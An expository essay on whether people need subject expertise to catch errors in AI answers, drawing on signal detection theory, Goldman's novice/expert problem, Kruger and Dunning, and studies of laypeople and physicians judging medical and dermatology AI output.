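# Whether people need domain expertise to catch AI errors

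## What catching an AI error involves

AI systems such as chatbots and coding assistants produce both right and wrong answers, often in equally confident prose, and the usual safeguard is a person who checks them. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. This safeguard works only if the person can recognise a flaw. Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2023), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, describe a participant who asked an AI assistant for a function to sign messages, tested it, saw the tests pass and submitted insecure code. The tests covered whether the code worked but not whether it was secure.

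Knowing more about cryptography would probably have helped, but that depends on what "knowing" and "helped" mean. Domain expertise is knowledge of the subject the AI's answer is about, such as cryptography in this case, pharmacology for a drug dose, or contract law for a clause. It is different from skill at using AI. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) similarly distinguishes domain experts, who have the background to judge whether an output is accurate, from oversight experts, who are trained to detect AI failures. A layperson has no training in the subject, and a novice has some training but little practice. The same person can be an expert in one field and a layperson in a related one. Many good programmers, for example, are laypeople in cryptography.

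### From suspicion to a better answer

To catch an error, a person has to suspect the answer, look for evidence, recognise the flaw, decide to override the AI and supply a better answer. A person can fail at any of these steps while managing the others. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) divides the process more coarsely into skepticism, verification and reliance, and separates attempted from successful verification. Nearly all the studies it reviewed measured reliance, meaning whether the AI's response affected the person's decision. Few measured skepticism. So when experts in an experiment rely less on wrong answers than laypeople do, the reader usually cannot tell which step their expertise helped with.

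Suspicion matters because most people do not check everything. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, nearly all in Germany and Switzerland. Among those who used chatbots, 38% said they always verified the output, 51% did so selectively and 11% never did. One respondent checked only when answers "seem wrong or unclear to me". How well this works depends on the respondent's ability to sense errors, which comes partly from knowing the subject. A pharmacist will notice a tenfold overdose that a patient would miss. Ryser and colleagues concluded that errors may go unnoticed where prior knowledge is low and intuitive cues are weak.

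Blanchard and colleagues point out that a person can also be suspicious of a whole category of AI content, such as citations or numerical claims, because AI systems often get it wrong. This takes some knowledge of AI but hardly any of the subject. It is unclear whether people do this, because none of the studies in the review varied the category of content. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation even when other available evidence contradicts it, makes such suspicion less likely.

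Checking effort is the work a person then puts into examining the answer, which researchers measure by time, sources opened, tests run or follow-up questions. To use that effort, the person needs some way to check the answer. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026) examines how Reddit users handle AI-generated legal advice. Some gave one chatbot's answer to another, which one user described as making the models "argue with each other". In about 30 posts, a fifth of the sample, users asked an AI and then took its answer to Reddit for criticism. Both methods let people check an answer without knowing the law, though two chatbots can make the same mistake and the Reddit users who reply may also be laypeople. A lawyer would be more likely to know which statute to open. General search skill also matters. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites earlier work in which people with low digital literacy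 were especially likely to encounter unreliable results when they used web search to verify claims.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) breaks monitoring into three conditions: the relevant cue has to be available, the overseer has to notice it, and the overseer has to interpret it correctly. A radiologist and a patient can look at the same brain scan, but only the radiologist can interpret it. How much knowledge interpretation takes varies a great deal with the task. Anyone who can do arithmetic can check a proposed solution to an equation by substituting it in, without knowing how to solve the equation. *Ascertaining Learning* (2026), which is about university mathematics, argues that oversight needs little competence when a task has an easy check like this and full competence when it doesn't, and that AI is most tempting on tasks without one. A student who can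 state the formal definition of a limit but cannot use it may struggle to validate an AI-generated argument that relies on it.

People can complete one of these steps and fail at the next, as a small experiment without AI shows. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Individual Differences in Detecting and Correcting Logical Errors in Mathematical Texts*, gave three flawed solutions to sixteen pupils at a selective Shanghai high school, eight of high mathematical ability and eight of average ability. One solution "proved" something plainly false, so pupils could tell from its conclusion that it contained an error. All eight high-ability pupils located the bad step, but only two of the average pupils did. On another task, five average pupils judged the solution wrong and five located the error, but only two could write a correct solution, compared with all eight high-ability pupils. The tasks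 used only basic school mathematics, so the groups probably differed more in how well they had mastered the material than in whether they had encountered it. They did not differ significantly in the time they took, though with sixteen pupils only a large difference would have been detectable.

A person detects an AI error when they judge a wrong answer to be wrong, whether or not they then act on it. People do not always act on the errors they detect. In *Human-in-the-loop error detection in an object organization task with a social robot*, participants correctly identified the robot's errors in 31 interactions, but in 7 of those they had told the robot that its picture of the objects was correct and reported the error only afterwards, on a questionnaire. They may have noticed the error late or let it pass. According to Gaube and colleagues, intervening requires authority and willingness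 as well as the domain knowledge to carry out the intervention. A junior nurse, for example, may see that a dose is wrong but lack the authority to change it.

A correct override requires the user to replace a wrong AI answer with a right one, not just detect the error, and this is where the need for subject knowledge is clearest. *VArify* (2026) presents a tool that lets users inspect and repair the intermediate steps behind AI answers in food science, and notes that a user's incorrect edits can carry over into the regenerated answer, so a justified rejection can still end in a new error. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment that invited overrides, participants correctly overrode wrong advice less than half the time, at 40.0% when the AI gave no explanation and 37.7% when it gave one, a difference well within chance.

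### Four outcomes and two reviewers

A person can accept or reject an AI's answer, which may be right or wrong. Accepting a wrong answer is overreliance, and rejecting a right one is a false override. Appropriate reliance means accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones.

Many experiments also record what the person thought before seeing the AI's advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) explains that if the person and the AI agreed from the start, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or already held the same view. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance with objective metrics, and 20 of them used this two-stage design. Twenty of the 22 also used lay users or crowd workers, often on tasks unrelated to their skills. Much of the research on reliance therefore provides little evidence about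 the effect of expertise.

Counting the errors a person catches is not enough to measure their skill, because someone who rejects every answer catches every error. Signal detection theory, a standard account of how a detector tells a signal from noise, deals with this problem. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed applying it to people who look for errors in AI output. In this account, each answer gives the reviewer a weaker or stronger impression that it is wrong. Wrong answers give stronger impressions on average, but they overlap with right answers, so the reviewer has to set a threshold and reject any answer above it. The position of the threshold reflects the reviewer's readiness to reject answers, which is called response bias. Sensitivity, written d′, is how well the impressions separate wrong answers from right ones. In the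 basic version of the theory, set out in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019), the impressions from right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, and d′ is the distance between their means in standard deviations.

Two observable rates suffice to calculate it. The hit rate is the share of wrong answers that the reviewer rejects, and the false-alarm rate is the share of right answers that the reviewer rejects. Then

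d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve: 0.5 becomes 0, 0.6 becomes about 0.25 and 0.1 becomes about −1.28.

Suppose an AI gives 100 answers, of which 20 are wrong, and two reviewers go through all of them.

| Outcome | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected (hits) | 12 | 12 |
| Wrong answers accepted (overreliance) | 8 | 8 |
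| Right answers rejected (false overrides) | 8 | 48 |
| Right answers accepted | 72 | 32 |
| Hit rate | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| False-alarm rate | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | about 1.5 | 0 |

Both reviewers catch 12 errors, so a study that counted only caught errors would rate them equally. But Reviewer B rejects 60% of the right answers as well as 60% of the wrong ones. Of the 40 answers B accepts, 8 are wrong, so the error rate is still 20%, as it was before the review. Rejecting 60% of the answers at random would, on average, give the same result. Reviewer A accepts 80 answers, of which 8 are wrong, so A's review halves the error rate to 10%.

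Reviewer A could also catch more errors without learning anything new, by lowering the threshold for rejecting an answer. To reject 16 of the 20 wrong answers at the same sensitivity, A would have to reject about 20 of the right ones instead of 8. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) makes this point about community health workers in India. A worker who rejects a correct answer falls back on her training, supervisors and peers, whereas a worker who acts on an incorrect one may give the wrong dose. A high readiness to reject is reasonable there and is not evidence of either skill or prejudice.

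Actual reviewers can resemble B more than one would like. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, analysed ten datasets with over 41,000 decisions, by people ranging from dermatologists to crowd workers judging hotel reviews. When the AI contradicted a person's first judgment and was wrong, people kept to their own answer 80% of the time. That sounds like vigilance until one sees that they also kept to it 66% of the time when the AI contradicted them and was right. Together the two rates give a d′ of only about 0.4. (The paper counts following correct advice as the hit, the reverse of the convention here, but d′ comes out the same.)

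Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, asked 24 people, most of them professionals, to judge GPT-5's answers to 15 critical-thinking questions. The researchers had planted errors in the conclusions of seven answers. People rejected an estimated 25% to 54% of the wrong answers, depending on length, and 19% to 29% of the right ones. For the shortest answers the two rates were about equal, so people showed almost no ability to tell wrong answers from right ones. The sample is too small to show much about the effect of length. The questions tested general reasoning, so a lack of specialist knowledge cannot explain why people missed the errors.

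An overseer may also flag a wrong answer for the wrong reason. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study in which language models do the overseeing, therefore records a "right-reason hit" only when the overseer names the criterion the answer violated. The same distinction applies to people. Someone who rejects a faulty legal answer only because the prose sounds stilted has not recognised the error.

### Necessary, sufficient or helpful

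The sentence "people need expertise to catch AI errors" can mean at least three things. It can mean that expertise is necessary, so people without it cannot catch the errors, or that it is sufficient, so people with it do catch them. It can also mean only that expertise helps, so people with it do better on average. Suppose experts reject 14 of 20 wrong answers and laypeople reject 8, with the same number of false alarms. Expertise helps in this case, but it is not necessary, since laypeople caught 8 errors, or sufficient, since experts missed 6. Someone could still wrongly cite these numbers as proof that only experts can check AI, or that even experts cannot.

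A single counterexample disproves the strict claims that expertise is necessary or sufficient for catching AI errors. Narrower claims are more worth debating, such as that expertise is necessary for errors with no easy way to check them, or that it is sufficient for someone with enough time and the authority to act. The claim that expertise helps also needs narrowing. In Berger and colleagues' data, people who did better unaided were also more accurate with AI advice, yet the signal detection analysis showed no systematic differences between high and low performers. One reading is that the better performers benefited from already having the right answer and were not much better at judging the AI's.

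Expertise might also make checking more effective. Statisticians call this moderation, because expertise changes how strongly checking effort affects the number of correct overrides. If ten extra minutes let experts correct several more answers but didn't help laypeople correct any, then "check more carefully" would be good advice for experts and close to useless for everyone else.

The most familiar view is that a checker must know the subject, because only someone with an idea of the right answer can see a flaw. Others reply that experts miss errors too. *DeepFact* (2026) gave PhD-level specialists hidden claims with known answers to verify, and reports the exercise under the heading "The Unreliability of Expert Verification". A third view is that a good method can substitute for knowledge. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025)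 offers some support for this, although its participants were undergraduates and older people checking school mathematics they already understood. Evidence that experts miss errors does not refute the first view, since expertise could be necessary without being sufficient. Refuting it would require showing that laypeople with a good method can catch the errors that supposedly only an expert can see.

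## The case that a checker must know the subject

The worry that people cannot judge claims about a subject they do not know is much older than AI. In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates asks whether a man can tell a real doctor from a pretender. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) gave the problem its modern form in *Experts*, where a novice has to decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe. The novice has no opinions on the subject, or too little confidence in them to use them, so he cannot check a claim against his own beliefs as another expert could.

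A layperson can still check some of what an expert says. Goldman calls a statement esoteric if only people with the expertise can tell whether it is true, and exoteric if others can tell too. The Shanghai pupils relied on an exoteric statement when they knew that a proof was flawed because its conclusion was plainly false. But many of an expert's premises are esoteric, and so is how well they support the conclusion. A layperson can therefore seldom judge the argument directly, by seeing that the premises are true and that the conclusion follows. Usually he can only judge it indirectly, by inferring from how the expert argues that she probably knows her subject.

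Goldman argued that someone who lacks an expert's reasons for a claim may still have reasons to think that the expert has good ones. He was disagreeing with another philosopher, John Hardwig, who had described this kind of reliance on experts as blind.

### Five kinds of evidence and one chatbot

Goldman lists five places where a layperson might find such reasons: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by third parties (including credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records. He ends by calling the novice's situation "a cause for neither elation nor gloom". Someone reading a chatbot's answer is usually worse off, because there is no rival expert to point out its mistakes.

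Skill in argument is little evidence of knowledge when an AI is doing the arguing. In a debate between people, a layperson may notice that one side answers every objection and the other cannot, which Goldman counts as some evidence that the first side knows more. He counts quick and smooth replies as much weaker evidence, since a well-coached witness can produce them too. DuVall (2026) applies Goldman's list to AI in the thesis *The Epistemic Limits of Language Models* and concludes that performance in argument no longer helps a layperson judge who knows more. A language model can quickly answer almost any objection, whether or not the answer is true.

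A user can imitate the agreement of other experts by asking a second chatbot. Here Goldman's warning about counting heads applies. If a guru's followers repeat whatever he says, a thousand of them add nothing to his word. Goldman shows this with Bayes' theorem. Let H be the claim, and let X and Y stand for the first and second source asserting it. Hearing both multiplies the odds that H is true by

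[P(X | H) / P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not H)].

The first factor is the weight of X's word alone, and the second is what Y adds. If Y is as likely to repeat X's errors as X's truths, the second factor is 1 and Y's agreement adds no evidence, even if Y doesn't always copy X. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, objects that the principle is not true in general and that Goldman's proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. The algebra does hold for a source that is equally likely to repeat truths and errors. Whether two chatbots with similar training behave like that is a factual question.

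Human experts' interests can matter a great deal. Goldman cites a study of published research on cancer drugs in which 38% of nonprofit-sponsored reports reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A chatbot's owner has interests and its training data has biases, but these will seldom differ from one answer about contract law to the next.

Specialists' appraisals and track records remain the most useful evidence for laypeople. Specialists can test a model and publish the results. Laypeople can also record how often a model is right, because a claim that only specialists can check today may be one that anyone can check later. Predicting an eclipse a century ahead takes training, but anyone can see whether it happens. Similarly, a person who could not write a spreadsheet formula may be able to see that its totals are wrong.

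Appraisals and track records mostly describe the AI as a whole. DuVall, for example, concludes that a language model can be a credible expert under the right conditions. But a person checking an answer needs to know whether that particular answer is wrong. If a model is right 95 times in 100, its record supports the five wrong answers exactly as much as the 95 right ones. In signal detection terms, a good record justifies a higher threshold for rejecting answers but doesn't improve sensitivity. A record broken down by type of content is more useful, because a user can see which categories, such as citations, to suspect.

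Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, is more pessimistic and argues that applying Goldman's criteria in disputed cases takes expertise. For example, a person can't tell whether scientists agree for good reasons or merely follow one another without knowing how much deference is normal in their field. Judging a track record can also take expertise. A driver can feel that new brake pads work but cannot tell whether the old ones needed replacing. Similarly, the programmer whose insecure function passed its tests could see that it worked but not that it was insecure.

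### The skills for doing and the skills for judging

Kruger and Dunning (1999) argued in *Unskilled and Unaware of It* that in many fields the skills needed to do a task well are the same ones needed to judge whether someone has done it well. For example, a person who does not know a rule of grammar will break it and will not notice when others do. In four studies, Cornell undergraduates took tests of humour, grammar or logic and estimated how they had done. Those in the bottom quarter scored at about the 12th percentile on average and placed themselves at about the 62nd.

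This famous result is weaker than it looks. People's estimates of their own ability correlate only loosely with their scores, so a group picked for very low scores will, on average, give estimates closer to the middle. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Kruger and Dunning replied that regression alone would make the best students misjudge themselves as badly as the worst, whereas the worst students' errors were much larger. But regression combined with a general tendency to overestimate oneself, which these students showed, would also produce larger errors at the bottom.

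These two facts could explain most of the pattern in the logic study, even if unskilled people were no worse than others at judging themselves. On average, students guessed that their score was at the 61st percentile. If every student had guessed exactly that, with no insight at all, the bottom quarter, who scored at the 12th percentile, would have overestimated themselves by 49 points, and the top quarter, at the 86th, would have underestimated themselves by 25. The real figures were 50 and 18. Citing a 2002 paper by Krueger and Mueller, Mars (2026) calls the effect "largely a statistical artifact" in *Transitive Expert Error and Routing Problems in Complex AI Systems*.

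For checking AI, how well people judge answers matters more than how they rate themselves, and two of Kruger and Dunning's other results measure this. In the first, 17 students from the bottom quarter of the grammar test and 19 from the top quarter returned weeks later to grade five classmates' tests. The top group's grades correlated with the true scores at 0.66 on average, and the bottom group's at 0.37. Regression does not explain this difference, since nobody was rating themselves. But 0.37 is well above zero, so the weaker students could judge to some extent, and the stronger ones were far from perfect. Grading a multiple-choice grammar test also amounts to taking it again, so a close link between doing well on the test and grading it well was almost inevitable. The link could be looser where an answer can be checked in some other way.

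The other result comes from an experiment in which 140 students attempted ten logic problems about which cards to turn over to test a rule. Students in the bottom quarter solved an average of 0.3 problems. The researchers then gave a random half of all the students about ten minutes of training, and the rest an unrelated task of the same length. Afterwards the students marked each of their own answers right or wrong. In the bottom quarter, those with training marked an average of 9.3 out of 10 accurately, and those without it 3.5. This is good evidence that knowing a subject improves error detection. It is also evidence that ten minutes of training can be enough on a narrow task.

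Kruger and Dunning recognized two exceptions to their argument. Basketball coaches can judge a dunk they could never perform. People also do not overrate themselves at tasks they have no idea how to begin, such as translating Slovenian proverbs. The second exception may hold less well when people use a chatbot, because it gives someone who could not have started the task a finished answer that looks easy to assess.

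### What a layperson sees instead

Research on expertise helps explain what a checker without subject knowledge lacks. Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981) had people sort physics problems into groups. Novices tended to group problems by the objects involved, such as springs or inclined planes, while experts grouped them by the principle that solved them, such as conservation of energy. Mars summarises this research as showing that experts have organised knowledge connecting surface features to the underlying causal relationships, which lets them recognise meaningful patterns quickly.

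The same difference would probably appear when people read AI answers. In the commentary *When the Machine Is Usually Right*, Stein imagines an office worker who asks an AI whether a contract clause is enforceable. A lawyer would look at what kind of clause it is and whether the precedents apply to it, while the office worker sees legal vocabulary, citations and a confident conclusion. Stein argues that people who have no standard for judging whether an answer is correct treat its fluency, structure and confidence as evidence that it is.

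Readers have some reason to judge a human author's knowledge by length and polish, because someone who does not understand a subject will often hesitate or contradict herself, and would find it hard to write three orderly pages about it. A language model can produce long, polished text just as easily when it is wrong. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, says that AI systems lack "failure markers" such as hesitation and self-doubt. That is too strong a claim about today's chatbots, which do sometimes say they are unsure, but these warnings help a reader only if they accompany wrong answers more often than right ones.

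The way chatbots are trained may be a further reason to distrust their tone. Goldman cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer's point that an expert's demeanour is an especially poor guide where demeanour itself is lucrative, as it is for expert witnesses. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers. If raters without the relevant knowledge reward answers that sound authoritative, training will make the tone more convincing without making the content more accurate.

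### The argument step by step

Many researchers who write about using AI accept some version of this case. *What Does It Take to Research with AI?* (Ribeiro, Santos and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 40 articles on AI in scientific research. The competency those articles reported most often was domain expertise and oversight of outputs, with 123 mentions against 55 for the next. The counts are rough because they pool two overlapping analyses. They record what the articles describe as necessary and don't test whether people can manage without it.

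In its strong form, the argument goes like this:

1. To tell wrong answers from right ones, a person needs some sign that is more common among the wrong ones.
2. Such a sign is either direct (a flaw in what the answer claims or how it reasons) or indirect (a fact about its presentation, its source or what others say about it).
3. Recognising a direct sign takes knowledge of the subject.
4. No indirect sign that a layperson can use tracks correctness from one answer to the next.
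5. Therefore a layperson cannot tell wrong answers from right ones.

Premise 3 is false for answers that are easy to check, such as a proposed solution to an equation. Its defenders can limit the argument to flaws that only someone who knows the subject can spot. The premise is then true by definition, but the conclusion covers only those flaws.

Premise 4 is the weakest. Fluency and confidence may well be useless, but the premise covers every indirect sign, so a single exception refutes it. Levy comes closest to defending it, but his cases are long-running public disputes, such as those over climate change, in which interested parties work hard to make the wrong side look credible. He notes that disputes a clear track record could settle tend not to persist, so his examples are the ones that easy signs have failed to settle. Nobody has selected AI answers in this way. A chatbot that invents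 a court case does not also forge the court's records, so a layperson can look the case up. Its absence doesn't prove the legal conclusion wrong, but it is a good reason to doubt it. Levy also concedes in a footnote that choosing between competing answers arguably takes less expertise than working one out from scratch.

Disagreement between two chatbots could be another exception, even if their agreement is weak evidence that an answer is right. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong, and a second model with similar training repeats 60 of the wrong answers and 855 of the 900 right ones. A layperson who rejects an answer whenever the two disagree will catch 40 errors and reject 45 right answers. That is a d′ of about 1.4, close to Reviewer A's, with no knowledge of the subject. The other 60 errors get through because both models give the same wrong answer. These figures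 are invented, and experiments are needed to establish how real models behave and whether tools that show users these disagreements improve their judgments.

Lange lists further signs that vary between answers. The question may lie outside the area in which the AI has been shown to work, or the user may know something the AI probably did not consider, such as an allergy that a patient forgot to mention. Laypeople may also be able to learn which sources to trust. In *The Emergent Basis of Expert Trust*, Douven and Kriegeskorte simulated communities using a large set of real people's probability judgments. The simulated agents gradually gave more weight to peers who outperformed them, although nobody had labelled those peers as experts. This supports Goldman on track records, but this kind of learning depends on experience of who turned out to be right, and it identifies good sources more readily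 than bad answers.

To refute the strong claim, an experiment would have to show that laypeople reject wrong answers reliably more often than right ones when the errors are esoteric and have no easy check. Even a small difference would be enough. Experiments on medical answers, in dermatology for instance, can show this only if they include right answers as well as wrong ones. Showing that laypeople can replace expert checkers is much harder, because they would have to tell right answers from wrong ones nearly as well as experts judging the same answers.

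The experiment would also have to rule out that participants had learned the subject along the way. Someone who spots a dangerous drug combination after an hour of reading about drug interactions has used knowledge of the subject, as defenders of the strong claim can fairly point out. But if an hour's reading counts as knowing the subject, the strong claim no longer implies that only people with professional training can check AI.

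## Medical and legal answers judged by laypeople

Medicine suits this kind of experiment because physicians can grade an AI's answers before laypeople see them. *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024; published in *NEJM AI* in 2025) reports one such experiment with about 300 people recruited online. The researchers took 150 questions that patients had posted on HealthTap, a site where registered physicians reply, and had GPT-3, an early language model, answer them too. Patients asked about everyday concerns, such as when to worry about a three-month-old's cough. Four physicians marked each AI answer as accurate, maybe accurate or inaccurate, and the researchers used these marks to sort the answers into a high-accuracy group of 84 and a low-accuracy group of 66.

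In the main experiment, 96 people each rated ten answers without knowing who or what had written them. The answers came from a pool of 30 written by doctors, 30 high-accuracy AI answers and 30 low-accuracy AI answers. Participants judged validity with a yes or no and gave all other ratings on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Participants' judgment | High-accuracy AI | Low-accuracy AI | Doctors |
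|---|---|---|---|
| Answer is valid | 95% | 87% | 81% |
| Answer is trustworthy | 4.26 | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Answer is complete and satisfactory | 4.03 | 3.77 | 3.55 |
| I understood the answer | 4.58 | 4.48 | 3.97 |
| I would follow the advice | 4.00 | 3.85 | 3.68 |
| I would look for more information | 3.65 | 3.88 | 3.94 |
| I would seek medical attention | 3.56 | 3.66 | 3.42 |

Laypeople called 87% of the low-accuracy AI answers valid, which is heavy overreliance, and 95% of the high-accuracy ones. If "not valid" counts as a rejection, these rates give a d′ of about 0.5, which would mean that laypeople could tell good answers from bad only slightly and were very reluctant to reject any. But the difference between the two rates may be due to chance, because the only significant difference in validity that Shekar and colleagues report is between the high-accuracy AI answers and the doctors'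 answers.

Participants were also nearly as willing to follow low-accuracy advice as high-accuracy advice (the difference was not significant). This is worrying, but they were about as inclined to look for more information about the low-accuracy answers (3.88) as to follow them (3.85), so many might have checked before acting. Participants only imagined being the patient, and someone with a sick baby may read an answer more carefully.

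### How bad were the bad answers?

The experiment's "low accuracy" group was broad. It included answers that one physician called accurate and three called maybe accurate, so a layperson who called such an answer valid was not clearly wrong.

The physicians who set these grades also knew they were grading an AI. Shekar and colleagues later asked three of them to grade the doctors' answers too, and they rated the AI's answers significantly less accurate than the doctors'. Six other physicians, who did not know the source of each answer, found no significant difference. Some answers in the low-accuracy group may therefore have been better than their grade. With only nine physicians, differences in personal taste could explain part of this, but the result still casts some doubt on the grades the study relies on.

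It also changes how to interpret the laypeople's preference for AI answers over doctors' answers. If physicians who don't know the source consider the two about equally accurate, laypeople are not making an obvious mistake by preferring the answers they understand better. Some of the doctors' HealthTap replies were hard to follow, including one that repeated the patient's whole question before advising a visit to a doctor.

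In another of the experiments, 98 people guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They were right 50% to 53% of the time, which is about chance, and were about as confident when wrong as when right. This result is weak evidence of how well people detect errors, because a person can recognise an AI's style without noticing that its advice is dangerous, and vice versa.

In the last experiment, 100 people saw answers labeled as coming from a doctor, an AI, or a doctor assisted by AI, regardless of their real source. The doctor label made people trust the high-accuracy AI answers more but had no significant effect on trust in the low-accuracy ones. A significant effect for one set of answers but not the other does not establish that the effects differ, so this result does not show that laypeople sensed something wrong with the low-accuracy answers despite the doctor label.

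### Sorting moles with an AI

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, had firmer ground truth because they used photographs of skin conditions whose diagnoses experts had confirmed, for example by biopsy. In their first experiment, 623 laypeople each classified 12 photographs as melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or nevus, an ordinary mole. Half the photographs showed melanomas. Participants had first read a short tutorial on the warning signs of melanoma, such as asymmetry and an irregular border, and practised on two examples with feedback.

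Participants judged each picture once with an AI's help and once without. The researchers chose twelve pictures for each person, ten that the AI got right and two that it got wrong. Some people saw only the AI's prediction and confidence. Others also saw a heat map of the areas that had influenced the prediction, similar pictures with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation from GPT-4V, a language model that can process images.

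Participants' accuracy rose from 69.7% without the AI to 75.8% with it, but they would have scored 83.3% by copying the AI every time. The table gives the change in percentage points for each kind of help.

| What the AI showed | AI right | AI wrong | All pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar pictures | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
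| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

*Nature Medicine* published the work in August 2026 under a new title, and the main figures appear unchanged. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI, gives the same gain of about 13 points and loss of about 21.

Written explanations produced the largest overall gain despite the loss of 21 points, because the AI was right five times as often as it was wrong. If the gain when the AI was right and the loss when it was wrong stayed the same at other levels of AI accuracy, written explanations would help laypeople on balance whenever the AI was right more than about 61% of the time, and would beat the bare prediction whenever it was right more than about 58% of the time. These thresholds treat all mistakes as equally bad, which they aren't in cancer diagnosis. Nearly all the improvement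 came from people mistaking fewer harmless moles for cancer. Accuracy on ordinary moles rose by 11 points, while accuracy on melanomas rose by half a point, a change well within chance.

The evidence that written explanations are worse than a bare prediction when the AI is wrong is also weaker than it looks in the table. The difference of about six points was not significant on its own, and neither was the difference of about five points when the AI was right. But whether the AI was right made a significantly larger difference to people who read an explanation than to people who saw only the prediction.

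### More deference or worse judgment?

With only two possible diagnoses, anyone who rejects a wrong prediction automatically gives the right one, so detecting an error also corrects it. If unaided laypeople were right about 69.7% of the pictures whether or not the AI was right about them, they would reject about 49% of the wrong predictions and 17% of the right ones when given a written explanation, and about 55% and 22% when given only the prediction. In signal detection theory, d′ measures how well people distinguish wrong predictions from right ones, and it would be about 0.9 in both cases. On this assumption, the explanations made laypeople less likely to reject predictions, right or wrong, but left their ability to tell them apart about the same.

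On these assumptions, the explanations made people less willing to reject the AI's predictions without changing how well they could tell when it was wrong. Unaided accuracy probably differed between the two sets of pictures, so the exact numbers are only illustrative. The conclusion that laypeople had some ability to tell when the AI was wrong is more secure. With written explanations, they would have rejected wrong predictions more often than right ones unless their unaided accuracy on the pictures the AI got wrong was below roughly 30%, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

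This result counts against the strong claim that laypeople cannot tell wrong answers from right ones, though not decisively. The participants had just learned the warning signs of melanoma, so they were arguably using knowledge of the subject. They were also judging the photograph themselves, so they could disagree with the AI without finding a flaw in its reasoning. Someone who asks a chatbot about a drug interaction usually has no independent view of the answer.

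A separate image model, not GPT-4V, made the diagnoses. Xu and colleagues gave GPT-4V each prediction, right or wrong, and instructed it to explain the reason for the prediction and list only criteria it was certain of. When the prediction was wrong, laypeople read a confident, one-sided case for the wrong diagnosis. The researchers acknowledge that their instructions may have made the tone more confident. A chatbot that was free to disagree or express doubt might mislead laypeople less.

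Even so, the explanations rarely contained anything made up. In one case the picture showed a dysplastic nevus, a mole that looks unusual but is not cancer. The AI called it melanoma, and the explanation was that the mole's two halves did not match. A layperson could check the picture and see that this seemed true. The mistake was to treat the asymmetry as stronger evidence of cancer than it was, and recognising that takes some knowledge of how odd a harmless mole can look. Goldman described this difficulty, in which a layperson can check a premise but not how well it supports the conclusion.

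Laypeople were also not very good at telling good explanations from poor ones. Three dermatologists rated the explanations for correctness and informativeness. When the AI was right but its explanation was poor, a written explanation improved laypeople's accuracy by roughly 9 to 12 points more than a heat map or a set of similar pictures did. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an MIT News article on the published study, that laypeople found explanations more convincing when they were vague or generic. When the AI was wrong, written explanations also made people's confidence a poorer guide to whether they were right.

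### Physicians with little accuracy to lose

In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians with an average of six years' practice had a much harder task. They typed their top three diagnoses for each of 12 pictures, with autocomplete suggestions from a list of 445 skin diseases. Most of the pictures showed atopic dermatitis, pityriasis rosea, Lyme disease or a rare skin lymphoma. The AI was right about 79% of the time.

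Without the AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time, and their three diagnoses included the right one 16.1% of the time. With the AI, these figures rose by 21.5 and 43.5 percentage points, to about 33% and 60%. When the AI was wrong, the physicians' accuracy barely changed, whichever kind of explanation they saw. Xu and colleagues concluded that the physicians were resilient to the AI's mistakes, and according to the subheading of Zewe's article, clinicians "caught AI errors".

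That is more than the figures can support. Laypeople started at about 70% accuracy, so they could lose far more than physicians, who started at 11.5% and could not lose more than 11.5 points even if they adopted every wrong suggestion. Laypeople with written explanations lost about 30% of the right answers they would otherwise have given. The same proportional loss among physicians would be about 3.5 points. Each physician saw only two or three pictures that the AI got wrong, so the physicians with written explanations made roughly 100 such judgments in all. About 11 of those would have been right without the AI, and a 30% loss would mean three or four fewer right answers, which an experiment of this size could easily miss.

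Accuracy is also the wrong measure of whether physicians detected the AI's errors. Suppose a physician mistakes a picture of Lyme disease for ringworm, then changes her answer to eczema because the AI suggested it. She has followed a wrong suggestion, but her accuracy hasn't changed, because both answers were wrong. A study would have to count how often physicians adopted the AI's wrong diagnosis.

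A physician who always copied the AI would have been right about 79% of the time, while the physicians were right 33% of the time. If their accuracy stayed near 11.5% when the AI was wrong, then when it was right they put its diagnosis first only about 40% of the time and included it among their three about 70% of the time. Some of their steadiness when the AI was wrong could therefore have come from caution about the AI in general.

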